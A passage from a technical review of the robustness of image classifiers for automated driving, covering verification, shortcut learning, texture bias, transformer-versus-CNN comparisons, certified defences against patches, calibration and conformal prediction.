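x(t) = (1 − t) · x + t · blurred(x),    0 ≤ t ≤ 1
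```

This set is an ImageStar with one generator, the difference between the blurred image and the sharp one. Because the set is a line rather than a ball in hundreds of thousands of dimensions, the verifier has to handle only one variable, even when the images differ greatly in their pixel values.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio built changes in brightness, contrast and position into their constraints as extra layers in front of the network. They tested a digit classifier with 1,481 nodes and 93% accuracy on 100 images that it classified correctly. For the smallest range of brightness and contrast, the solver reached a result for all 100 images in about a second each, and only 2 were robust. For shifts of up to one pixel, it reached a result for only 5 images within the limit of 200 seconds each, and none of the 5 was robust. Whole-pixel shifts of at most one pixel in each direction give only nine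 images, so an engineer could test them all without a solver. The network was small and mediocre even in 2018, so its failure rate is weak evidence about today's networks. The experiment does show that a verifier can check robustness to lighting changes that cannot be expressed as a limit on how much each pixel may change.

Geometric changes are harder to verify because a rotated or shifted image must be resampled onto the pixel grid, and the resulting images no longer form a straight line. Das and colleagues note that verifiers usually divide the range of angles or positions into many small pieces and prove each one separately. For patches, where an attacker may repaint one rectangle of the image, they similarly use one proof for each position.

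In VNN-COMP's MetaRoom problems, networks classify indoor objects in images of 32×56 pixels while the camera moves very slightly. Ladner and colleagues give as examples a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre along one axis and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. At 30 frames per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 46 centimetres between two frames, 46,000 times as far as that shift. The camera movements are so small partly because the problem set converts each one into a lowest and highest value for every pixel, which discards the fact that the pixels all change together.

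Another set of verification problems puts an image generator in front of the network under test. The generator, also a neural network, takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces the camera image. The verifier has to prove that the distance estimated from the image stays close to the distance that went in. There are only five inputs, and a safety engineer would recognise the requirement. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If it can't produce a trailer with its lights off, the proof doesn't cover that case, and the developers would have to discover the gap by testing against real photographs.

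## Reliance on texture and context, and proposed replacements for convolution

Fog changes a camera image far more than any certified radius covers, yet a driver can usually still see a pedestrian through it. Whether a network can do the same depends on which features it uses to recognise pedestrians. The network learns these features during training, so developers do not choose them directly.

### How training produces shortcuts

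The loss depends only on the share that the network gives to the correct class, so training strengthens any feature that raises this share. If nearly all photographs of cows in a data set also show grass, a network that detects grass gets most of them right without learning anything about horns or legs. It is also unlikely to learn those features later. Once grass has raised the share for "cow" to 0.99, the derivative for the "cow" score is only −0.01, compared with −0.33 in the pedestrian example in the first section, so these photographs hardly change the weights.

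Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a rule a shortcut if it works on test images from the same source as the training images but fails under other conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when position no longer indicated the class. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) could each separate the classes in the training images, and nothing in those images marked shape as the intended rule.

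That network was fully connected. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so it could not have used position in this way, but it can still use a background. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and could then guess reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

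Conventional test sets can't expose such a rule, because the test scans contain the token too. The error bounds in the second section assume that test and operational images come from the same distribution, but a shortcut fails only under distribution shift, when the images in use differ from the training images. Collecting more data from the same hospitals would not have helped, and Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large data sets usually contain many shortcuts.

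### Cats with elephant skin

People recognise objects mainly by shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional networks rely on shape or texture. They made 1,280 images, in 16 categories, in which the two disagree. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant, for example. Volunteers saw an image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images.

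Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time. ResNet-50 classified the cat with elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with a score of 63.9%.

A network that relies on texture can score well on ImageNet. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which each output depends on only a small square of the image. With squares of 9×9 pixels, too small to show the outline of a dog, the correct class was among the network's top five for 70.0% of images, compared with 92.9% for the full ResNet-50.

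Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images based 81% of its answers on shape. It was also more robust to almost every distortion they tested except blur, although it had trained on none of them. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2%, down from 76.1%, but training on both sets and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs raised it to 76.7%. An object detector built on this fine-tuned network scored 75.1 on a standard test, compared with 70.7 for one built on the ordinary network.

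Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the interpretation. They point out that the repainting carried over colour and pieces of outline along with texture, and that it covered the background as well as the object. They also note that the icons on the volunteers' screen were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. In their own tests, they weakened one cue at a time, rather than setting two against each other, and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. They disrupted shape by cutting the image into 9 or 36 tiles and shuffling them, and reduced texture by smoothing fine detail with an edge-preserving filter.

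| | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| Vision transformer trained with captions (CLIP) | 96% | 76% | 95% |

They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, which survives in 9 tiles but not in 36. However, by their own measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left less than a fifth of the shape, so the smaller loss from smoothing may partly reflect a weaker intervention. This makes comparisons between columns less reliable than comparisons down each column. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, and better training more than doubled what the network kept under the hardest shuffle.

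Reliance on texture also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing the texture reduced the same architecture's accuracy much more on satellite and aerial images than on everyday photographs, presumably because fields and housing estates have little else to distinguish them. A developer therefore can't assume that results from everyday photographs carry over to a camera that looks down from an aircraft.

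### Noise, blur and bad weather

ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark for performance on corrupted images, applies 75 corruptions to ImageNet photographs, covering noise, blur, weather and compression at several strengths. Researchers summarise the results as a mean corruption error, where lower is better. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) reviews attempts to lower this error. Training on one kind of corruption does not protect a network against others, so adding rain to the training images may not help the network handle snow. Mixing many random alterations works better, as does starting from a network already trained on a very large collection of images.

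Tests on traffic signs show the danger more directly. In *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection*, Temel, Alshawi and colleagues (2019) took 49 real driving videos and 49 simulated ones and added 12 conditions, including rain, snow, haze, shadow, blur and a dirty lens, at five levels of severity. Nineteen teams entered a competition on these videos in 2017. The best system, built from convolutional networks, missed 68% of the signs (a recall of 0.32), and 45% of the signs it reported were wrong (a precision of 0.55). Severe conditions lowered precision by an average of 0.17 and recall by an average of 0.28 across the best four systems.

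Those systems are old, and at the highest level even a person can barely see small or distant signs, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to how a current car would perform. The experiment is still useful because it varied one condition at a time, which road testing cannot do. Temel and colleagues also found that results on the real and simulated videos rose and fell together across conditions, with a rank correlation of 0.915 for recall, and concluded that simulators can predict robustness on the road. That conclusion goes too far, because they had added the rain and snow to the real videos with the same video-editing software. The correlation supports the use of simulated streets but leaves open whether simulated rain affects a network as real rain does.

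### Vision transformers

A convolutional filter covers a few neighbouring pixels, so information from opposite sides of an image meets only after many layers. A vision transformer can combine it in the first layer. It cuts the image into patches, often 16×16 pixels, and converts each patch into a list of numbers. A 224×224 image gives 196 patches. Trained matrices then compute three vectors for each patch *i*: a query *q*(*i*), a key *k*(*i*) and a value *v*(*i*). In an attention layer, every patch collects information from all the others:

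```
weight(i, j) = softmax over j of  q(i) · k(j) / √d
output(i)    = sum over j of  weight(i, j) · v(j)
```

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. If one patch's scaled products with three keys are 2, 1 and 0, its weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and its output is the weighted average of the three values. Unlike a convolutional filter's weights, which are the same for every image, attention weights depend on what the patches contain, so a patch that shows part of a coat can draw on a distant one that shows a face. Attention makes formal verification harder because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the image, so the linear constraints in the previous section no longer describe the network exactly.

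Early studies reported that transformers were much more robust than convolutional networks. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) found that these studies had compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, with transformers that have about 86 million, and had often trained the two on different data with different methods. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review, makes the same criticism. Bai and colleagues instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million weights and almost the same accuracy on ImageNet.

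The advantage disappeared under adversarial attack. Without adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, the strongest attack made both networks misclassify every image when it could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. After adversarial training, DeiT-S classified 40.3% of images correctly under a PGD attack and ResNet-50 classified 32.3%. When Bai and colleagues replaced ReLU in the ResNet with GELU, the smoother function that transformers use, ResNet-50 also reached 40.3%.

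Better training removed only part of the transformer's advantage on corrupted images. The mean corruption error was 57.9 for ResNet-50 and 48.0 for the transformer, DeiT-S. The best training recipe Bai and colleagues found for the ResNet lowered its error to 52.3, which closed a little over half of the gap. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult real photographs, the same recipe raised the ResNet's accuracy from 3.2% to 6.3%, about half the transformer's 12.2%. Bai and colleagues attributed the remaining advantage to attention.

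A year later, two of the same researchers helped show that attention was unnecessary. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained every network the same way and copied other parts of the transformer into a ResNet. They cut the image into patches at the start, enlarged the filters from 3×3 to up to 11×11, and removed some of the activation and normalisation layers. The resulting convolutional network had a corruption error of 42.3, compared with 42.8 for DeiT-S and 51.2 for the original ResNet-50, and it beat the transformer more clearly on sketches and artistic renditions. Much of the improvement came from the patches. In one version of the ResNet, 16-pixel patches alone lowered the error from 50.1 to 44.3, though accuracy on clean images fell by 1.2 percentage points.

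Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, sought a fair comparison in a different way. They let each network keep its own best training recipe, since a shared recipe can handicap one side, and mostly used networks pretrained on the same large collection. The largest ConvNeXt, a convolutional design that borrows from transformers, reached 61.1% on ImageNet-A, while the two large transformers reached 59.5% and 47.1%. Across all their tests they found no clear winner.

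They also tested for shortcuts directly by joining a handwritten digit to a small photograph, so that either half predicted the label. Accuracy stayed near 100% for almost every network when they later swapped the photographs at random, but fell to about 50%, which is chance, when they swapped the digits. Like the convolutional networks, the transformers had ignored the photograph, which was the harder half, although attention gave them access to the whole image. In a second test, objects were harder to recognise on a background from the wrong class than on one from their own class. The difference was 2.9 percentage points for the largest ConvNeXt and 4.0 to 4.5 for the transformers.

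Recent comparisons again favour transformers, at least over older convolutional networks. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests OpenAI's CLIP networks, which were trained on images with captions. The transformers were substantially more accurate and more robust than the ResNets trained on the same data, across six fields of use, including driving. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) also finds CLIP's transformers generally more robust than its ResNets, although the larger CLIP networks were less robust than the smaller ones. Both results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, who closed the gap with changes that a ResNet lacks.

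The table separates the sources of improvement by listing what each comparison held constant.

| Change | Held constant | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repainted training images (Geirhos and colleagues) | ResNet-50 architecture | Answers that follow shape | 22% → 81% |
| Modern training (Burgert and colleagues) | ResNet-50 architecture | Accuracy kept with 36 tiles shuffled | 28% → 62% |
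| Best training found (Bai and colleagues) | ResNet-50 architecture | Mean corruption error | 57.9 → 52.3 |
| Transformer in place of that ResNet (Bai and colleagues) | Approximate size and training data | Mean corruption error | 52.3 → 48.0 |
| Patches, large filters, fewer layers of some types (Wang and colleagues) | Training recipe, approximate computing cost | Mean corruption error | 51.2 → 42.3 |
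| Training with captions (Burgert and colleagues) | Transformer size | Accuracy kept with 36 tiles shuffled | 64% → 76% |

Architecture makes a difference, and a large one in the fifth row. But a developer can get gains of similar size through training while keeping convolution, and the evidence that attention itself causes the architectural gains is weak.

### Capsule networks

Max pooling discards the exact positions of parts, so a network may detect a head and two legs but not whether they fit together. Capsule networks are meant to preserve this information. A capsule is a group of neurons that outputs a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that a certain part or object is present, and its direction describes the pose. Each part's capsule uses trained matrices to predict the pose of every object the part might belong to. A procedure called dynamic routing then sends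 most of the capsule's output to the object for which its prediction matches those from other parts.

Suppose a "head" capsule and a "legs" capsule make identical predictions of length 1 for a pedestrian and exactly opposite ones for a cyclist. At first each divides its output equally between the two objects. The cyclist predictions cancel. The pedestrian predictions add up to a vector of length 1, which a squashing function, *s*²/(1 + *s*²), shortens to 0.5. The network then shifts each part's output towards the object that matches its prediction and repeats the calculation:

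| Round | Share sent to "pedestrian" | Length of "pedestrian" output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) reported that capsule networks handle unfamiliar viewpoints better than convolutional networks. It compared one of each that were about equally accurate on ordinary handwritten digits. On digits with small random distortions, such as rotation and stretching, that neither network had seen in training, the capsule network classified 79% correctly and the convolutional network 66%.

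*Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) examined which components of the capsule network produced its gain in robustness. Besides pose matrices and dynamic routing, which were supposed to connect parts to wholes, capsule networks differ from ordinary ones in their loss function, their squashing step and an extra training task, reconstructing the input image. The pose matrices and dynamic routing turned out to harm robustness. Other components helped, and simple convolutional networks that adopted them were more robust than the capsule network. As in the early transformer studies, the original paper changed several things at once and attributed the gain to the most distinctive one. Both capsule papers also relied heavily on small, simple images, so even the original result offered little support for use in traffic.

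### Small receptive fields against printed patches

An attacker who cannot alter the camera's data can still put a printed sticker in the scene. Each final output of an ordinary deep network depends on most or all of the image, so one small patch can influence them all. Better training reduces this danger. When Bai and colleagues covered up to 10% of each image with adversarial patches, ResNet-50 classified 19.7% of images correctly. Training it on randomly altered images, including some with rectangles pasted in from other images, raised its accuracy to 52.4%, compared with 47.7% for the transformer they tested. These results are for one attack and do not guarantee similar accuracy against others.

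Limiting the receptive field, the area of the image that each output depends on, makes a guarantee possible. Take a network whose outputs each cover 17×17 pixels, at intervals of eight pixels. On a 224×224 image they form a 26×26 grid, or 676 outputs. A square patch of 32×32 pixels, about 2% of the image, touches at most

```
(32 + 17 − 1) / 8 = 6 outputs in each direction,  6 × 6 = 36 in all
```

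Suppose each output casts one vote for a class. The patch can change at most 36 votes, and each change can move a vote from the leading class to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. If "stop sign" leads by more than 72 votes, no patch of that size can change the answer, regardless of its content or position. The network must count votes or otherwise limit each output's contribution, because in a plain average a single very large output could outweigh the rest. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) removes the small window with suspiciously strong evidence for a class before adding up the remainder, which gives a tighter guarantee.

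Small receptive fields reduce accuracy, as Geirhos and colleagues found when they tested BagNets. Top-five accuracy on ImageNet photographs was 92.9% for the full ResNet-50, compared with 86.4% for a BagNet limited to squares of 33×33 pixels, 80.3% for 17×17 and 70.0% for 9×9. On the repainted images, where only larger shapes were informative, the 9×9 network reached 10.0% even after training on them, compared with 79.0% for ResNet-50. A small receptive field therefore provides protection against patches by forcing the network to rely on local detail, which is the weakness that the cue-conflict experiment exposed.

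*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) avoids this trade-off by masking the image without changing the network. For a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image, 36 overlapping masks of 64×64 pixels ensure that at least one covers the patch completely, wherever it is. The program classifies the image once under each mask. If all 36 answers agree, it accepts that answer. Otherwise, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer and repeats the test with a second mask added. If a minority answer stays the same under every second mask, the program accepts it. If none does, it keeps the majority answer.

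If the network classifies an image correctly under every pair of masks, an attacker's patch is guaranteed not to make the final answer wrong. If the majority answer is wrong, the network still gives the right answer under the mask that covers the patch, and adding any second mask doesn't change that answer because the patch is already hidden. If the majority answer is right, a wrong dissenting answer is rejected because the network gives the right answer when the second mask covers the patch.

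With a vision transformer as the classifier, PatchCleanser reached 83.9% accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs and 62.1% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image. Its main drawback is computing time, because each frame needs at least 36 runs of the network, or 1,080 runs per second at 30 frames per second. Checking whether a test image qualifies for the guarantee takes up to 666 runs.

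Small objects are a harder limit. At least one mask always hides a pedestrian who fills only 12×30 pixels, so the network cannot recognise them in that masked image and the guarantee never covers them. A better method could not remove this limit entirely, because a patch larger than the pedestrian could cover them. The guarantee also depends on the assumed size and number of patches, and it does not protect against shortcuts the network learned in training.

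### A transformer proposal for cars

Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, try to connect transformers to ISO 26262. The standard allows ASIL decomposition, in which engineers divide a strict safety requirement between redundant components, each with a lower ASIL, provided the components are sufficiently independent. The proposed network has a separate encoder for each type of input, such as camera images and lidar (laser distance measurements). Each encoder converts its input into vectors in a shared space, where attention combines them, and decoders produce outputs such as object boxes or driving commands. If the camera fails, the lidar encoder is supposed to supply enough information for the car to continue with reduced performance.

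Kirchner and colleagues present their design as a concept, and the paper contains no trained network, no test with a failed sensor and no comparison with a convolutional system. They leave open how to verify that the encoders are independent, how to monitor the shared space, how to validate operation after a failure and how to run such a network efficiently on a car's hardware.

The first of these is the most serious because the proposed implementation seems to give up much of the independence the concept needs. It projects the lidar points onto the camera's image plane, aligns them with the camera picture and passes the combined data to a single vision transformer. An error in that transformer, or in the alignment, would affect both sensors at once. Separate encoders would not be enough to fix this either. If the camera alone predicts the labels well in training, minimizing the loss does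 little to make the network learn from lidar, just as it did little to make the network learn about the cow's horns. The network could then barely use its redundant input, and the developers would find out only by training it and switching the camera off.

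## Forced and overconfident answers, and networks that can abstain

A classifier whose classes are "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "empty road" has to choose one of them even if the camera shows a cow or only fog. Engineers usually treat the winning class's softmax score as the network's confidence, so an obvious remedy is to have the network abstain when that score is low. Abstaining makes a system safer only if the score is low when the answer is wrong.

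### What a softmax share measures

Suppose the scores are 10 for "pedestrian", 2 for "cyclist" and 1 for "empty road". Raising *e* to each score gives 22,026, 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by their total gives shares of 0.9995, 0.0003 and 0.0001. The 0.9995 is calculated from the scores, not from counted errors, so it doesn't mean that the network is wrong about one time in 2,000. The shares depend only on the gaps between the scores. Scores of −10, −18 and −19 give the same shares, so a cow that matches all three classes badly can receive the same 0.9995 as a clear pedestrian.

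Training tends to make the gaps between a network's class scores too large. Once the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the loss by enlarging the scores. The network makes more mistakes on new images, but its scores for them are also large.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured the result. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. To measure the mismatch, they sorted the answers into 15 bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

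```
ECE = sum over bins of  (answers in bin / all answers) · |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|
```

Guo and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It was 4.9% for a five-layer network from the 1990s and 16.5% for a modern 110-layer network, which was more accurate but much more overconfident. Greater depth and width, batch normalisation and weaker penalties on large weights were all associated with worse calibration, though Guo and colleagues do not claim to have proved that these factors cause it.

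Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all scores by one number *T*, which developers choose using images held back from training. With *T* = 4, the scores in the example become 2.5, 0.5 and 0.25, and the top share falls from 0.9995 to 0.81. The order of the scores stays the same, so the network's answers don't change. Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

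Calibration error is an average, so a program can have a low calibration error and still be useless. If 1% of image regions contain a pedestrian, a program that outputs "pedestrian, 0.01" for every region is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which regions contain one. Temperature scaling also assumes that the held-back images come from the same distribution as the images in operation.

### High confidence far from the training data

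Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this overconfidence follows from the architecture of ReLU networks. If all the pixel values of an image are multiplied by a growing number α, each ReLU switches on or off only a limited number of times. Beyond some value of α, none of them switches again, so the network becomes a single linear function and the class scores change at constant rates. Unless two classes have identical weights in that region, for almost every starting image one score's lead over the others keeps growing, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

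Suppose there are two classes, and the higher score leads by 0.1 for each unit of α. At α = 1 the lead is 0.1 and the leading class's softmax share is 0.52, while at α = 100 the lead is 10 and the share is 0.99995. A temperature of 4 lowers the share at α = 100 to 0.92, but with the same temperature the share is 0.99995 again at α = 400. Temperature scaling therefore only changes the value of α at which the network becomes overconfident.

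The proof assumes that pixel values can grow without limit, but real ones run from 0 to 1. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise until ordinary networks reached 99.9% confidence, then clipped the pixels back to the valid range. Confidence stayed above 95% for at least 98.7% of the noise images on each of four data sets. Without scaling, a CIFAR-10 network still had an average confidence of 83% on noise and 80% on photographs of house numbers, although neither belongs to any of its ten classes.

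Changing the output layer can remove the effect described in the theorem. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose probability exceeds that of every other class far from the training data. This is proved, but only for images very far from the training data, whereas an image of a pedestrian in an unusual costume is quite close to it.

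### Why confident errors are dangerous

Functional safety relies on detecting failures. If a camera cable breaks, the car's diagnostics detect the missing signal, and the car can use its radar or slow down. Similarly, Guo and colleagues write that if a network cannot confidently predict whether something is in the way, the car should rely more on its other sensors for braking. A wrong "empty road" output with a confidence of 0.9995 does not trigger this response. The car keeps driving, and the high confidence may even cause the sensor-fusion software to override a correct radar reading.

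Object detectors report only boxes whose score exceeds a threshold, so a pedestrian they miss usually has no box and therefore no confidence value that another component could check. To abstain in such cases, a detector would have to output its uncertainty for every part of the image, including the parts that look empty.

### Averaging over many possible networks

Many sets of weights fit the training images about equally well but give different answers on unfamiliar ones. A Bayesian network uses this by giving each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value. In principle, Bayes' theorem determines the distribution:

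```
P(weights | data)  ∝  P(weights) · P(data | weights)
```

The network's output is then the average of the softmax shares over all possible weights. If this average were calculated exactly, the probabilities would be correct given the assumed prior and architecture, but nobody can do that for millions of weights. Variational methods approximate the distribution over the weights with a simpler one, typically storing a mean and a spread for each weight, which doubles the memory needed.

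Monte Carlo dropout is a cheaper approximation. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen neurons to zero, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally switch it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run each image through the network many times, and average the results. The variation between runs provides information that the average alone lacks:

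```
             run 1           run 2           average
image A      0.5, 0.5        0.5, 0.5        0.5, 0.5
image B      1.0, 0.0        0.0, 1.0        0.5, 0.5
```

Image A is itself ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty), so more training data would not help. For image B, each run is certain but the runs contradict each other, so the uncertainty comes from the model (epistemic uncertainty), and more data could reduce it. To separate the two, developers calculate the entropy of the average prediction, which measures how evenly the probability is spread across the classes, and subtract the average entropy of the individual runs. The result is 0 for image A and 0.69 for image B.

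A deep ensemble takes the same average over several networks, each trained separately from different random starting weights. It offers no guarantee either. It needs as many runs, and as much storage, as it has members. (Voting, where the members' agreement decides the answer, is a separate use of several networks.)

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared these methods under distribution shift. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each, and measured the calibration error on all 80 corrupted versions of the test set. The table gives the median error and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the corrupted versions exceeded.

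| Method | Runs per image | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1 | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 128 | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Variational Bayesian network | 128 | 6.4% | 18.7% | Not reported | Not reported |
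| Ensemble of ten | 10 | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling helped with mild corruption but much less with severe corruption. Ensembles were the most robust, and five members were enough to get most of the benefit. Their extra weights alone do not explain this robustness, because doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its calibration under medium or severe shift. The variational network did best on shifted handwritten digits, but the researchers found the method hard to get working on ImageNet.

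Later work supports these rankings. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) reports that Monte Carlo dropout underestimates epistemic uncertainty in practice. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), ensembles again had the best accuracy and calibration, ahead of a variant that uses fewer resources because its members share most of their weights. The Monte Carlo dropout network tested there classified 93.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, with a calibration error of 2.1%. On the most severely corrupted images, its accuracy fell to 57.8% and its confidence became much less reliable, with a calibration error of 25.1%.

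### Evidence and distance in a single run

At 30 frames per second, an ensemble of five networks needs 150 network runs per second, and Monte Carlo dropout with 50 runs per frame needs 1,500. Other designs try to estimate uncertainty from a single run.

An evidential output layer replaces softmax with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class shares. In a common version, each positive score counts as evidence for its class. With *K* classes:

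```
evidence      e(k) = ReLU(score of class k)
total         S    = sum over k of (e(k) + 1)
share         p(k) = (e(k) + 1) / S
uncertainty   u    = K / S
```

Scores of 10, 2 and 1 give *S* = 16, a share of 0.69 for "pedestrian" and an uncertainty of 0.19. Softmax would give the same probabilities for scores of −10, −18 and −19, but these negative scores provide no evidence, so each class gets a share of one third and the uncertainty is 1.

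Training provides no correct value of *u* to learn from, because a label gives the class of an image but not how much evidence the image contains. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* cites a demonstration that evidential networks can have identical training losses but different epistemic uncertainties. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) conclude that the uncertainty is relative, not absolute. It may rank images by uncertainty, but a value such as 0.19 has no fixed meaning that a safety requirement could use.

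The theory is still in dispute, and *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) finds errors in the proofs of an earlier critique. There is also experimental evidence of a problem. In *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) found that a standard evidential network mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and they link this to whether training includes unfamiliar examples. The layer also has the problem that Hein and colleagues identified. If a score keeps rising as the image moves away from the training data, the evidence rises too, and *u* falls towards zero.

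Distance-aware layers avoid that growth by scoring an image by how close it is to known examples. One version stores a typical feature vector for each class and gives the class a score of exp(−*d*²), where *d* is the distance from the image's features to that vector. A distance of 0.5 gives a score of 0.78, and a distance of 3 gives 0.0001. The scores need not add up to one, so an image far from every class can score near zero for all of them, and the system can treat it as unfamiliar.

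Hein and colleagues proved that a classifier that builds its scores from such terms, using distances between the images themselves, gives all classes nearly equal softmax probabilities far from the training data. A convolutional network with a distance-aware last layer loses this guarantee because it measures distances between features, and its earlier layers may give a cow and a pedestrian almost the same features. Designers therefore limit how much those layers can shrink distances, much as orthogonal layers do. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) argues that training with a loss term that pulls each class's features together makes unfamiliar images harder to detect.

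In an early test on shifted images, Ovadia and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from stored reference points, as the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network. It did no better than two other last-layer methods, both of which did worse than the ordinary network. Their design did not restrict the earlier layers, so the result is weak evidence about newer designs that do.

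### Sets of labels with a guarantee

Conformal prediction works with any trained network and returns a set of labels instead of one. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate, for example 5%, and sets aside labelled calibration images. Each image's nonconformity score is 1 minus the share the network gave to the correct class. With 2,000 images and a 5% error rate, the threshold *q* is the 1,901st smallest score, because (2,000 + 1) × 0.95 rounds up to 1,901. For a new image, the set contains every class whose share is at least 1 − *q*.

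With shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and *q* = 0.7, the set contains only "pedestrian". With *q* = 0.8 it also contains "cyclist". This two-class set can be more useful than a plain refusal, since the car should brake for either one.

The set contains the correct label with a probability of at least 95%, however badly calibrated the network is. The proof requires only that the calibration images and the new image be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to have any of the 2,001 possible ranks, so the chance that it is among the lowest 1,901 is just over 95%.

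In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026) compared conformal prediction with Monte Carlo dropout on two convolutional networks that classify small greyscale pictures of clothing. For dropout, they ran each picture through the network 50 times.

| | VGG16 variant | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary network | 93.0% | 89.7% |
| Calibration error, ordinary network | 5.66% | 2.82% |
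| Calibration error with Monte Carlo dropout | 5.61% | 1.37% |
| Conformal sets that contain the correct label | 95% | 95% |
| Conformal sets with more than one label | 5.6% | 19.6% |

Dropout halved GoogLeNet's calibration error but hardly changed that of the larger VGG16 variant, whose 50 runs gave almost the same answer each time. Conformal prediction reached its target for both networks. If the system abstains whenever a picture's set contains more than one label, it abstains 3.5 times as often with GoogLeNet as with the VGG16 variant. About 400 of the 8,000 sets omit the correct label, so up to about 6% of GoogLeNet's remaining answers could be wrong.

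Ruijs and colleagues recommend conformal prediction for high-stakes decisions, but their test images came from the same collection as the calibration images. Exchangeability therefore held, and the experiment could not show what happens when it fails. If the calibration images show dry roads and the car drives into fog, the 95% guarantee no longer applies. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* describes an adaptive version with a guarantee that holds when the data shift over time. It adjusts the threshold after each mistake, so it needs the correct label soon after each prediction, which a moving car seldom gets.

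The guarantee is also an average over all images. If 1% of them show pedestrians, the sets could omit "pedestrian" every time and still contain the correct label for 99% of images. Developers can calibrate each class separately, but they then need enough images of each. An error rate of one in a million for pedestrians would require about a million calibration images of them, because with fewer the method has to include every label. The method needs little computing, since each prediction takes one run of the network and a few comparisons.

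### When abstaining prevents errors

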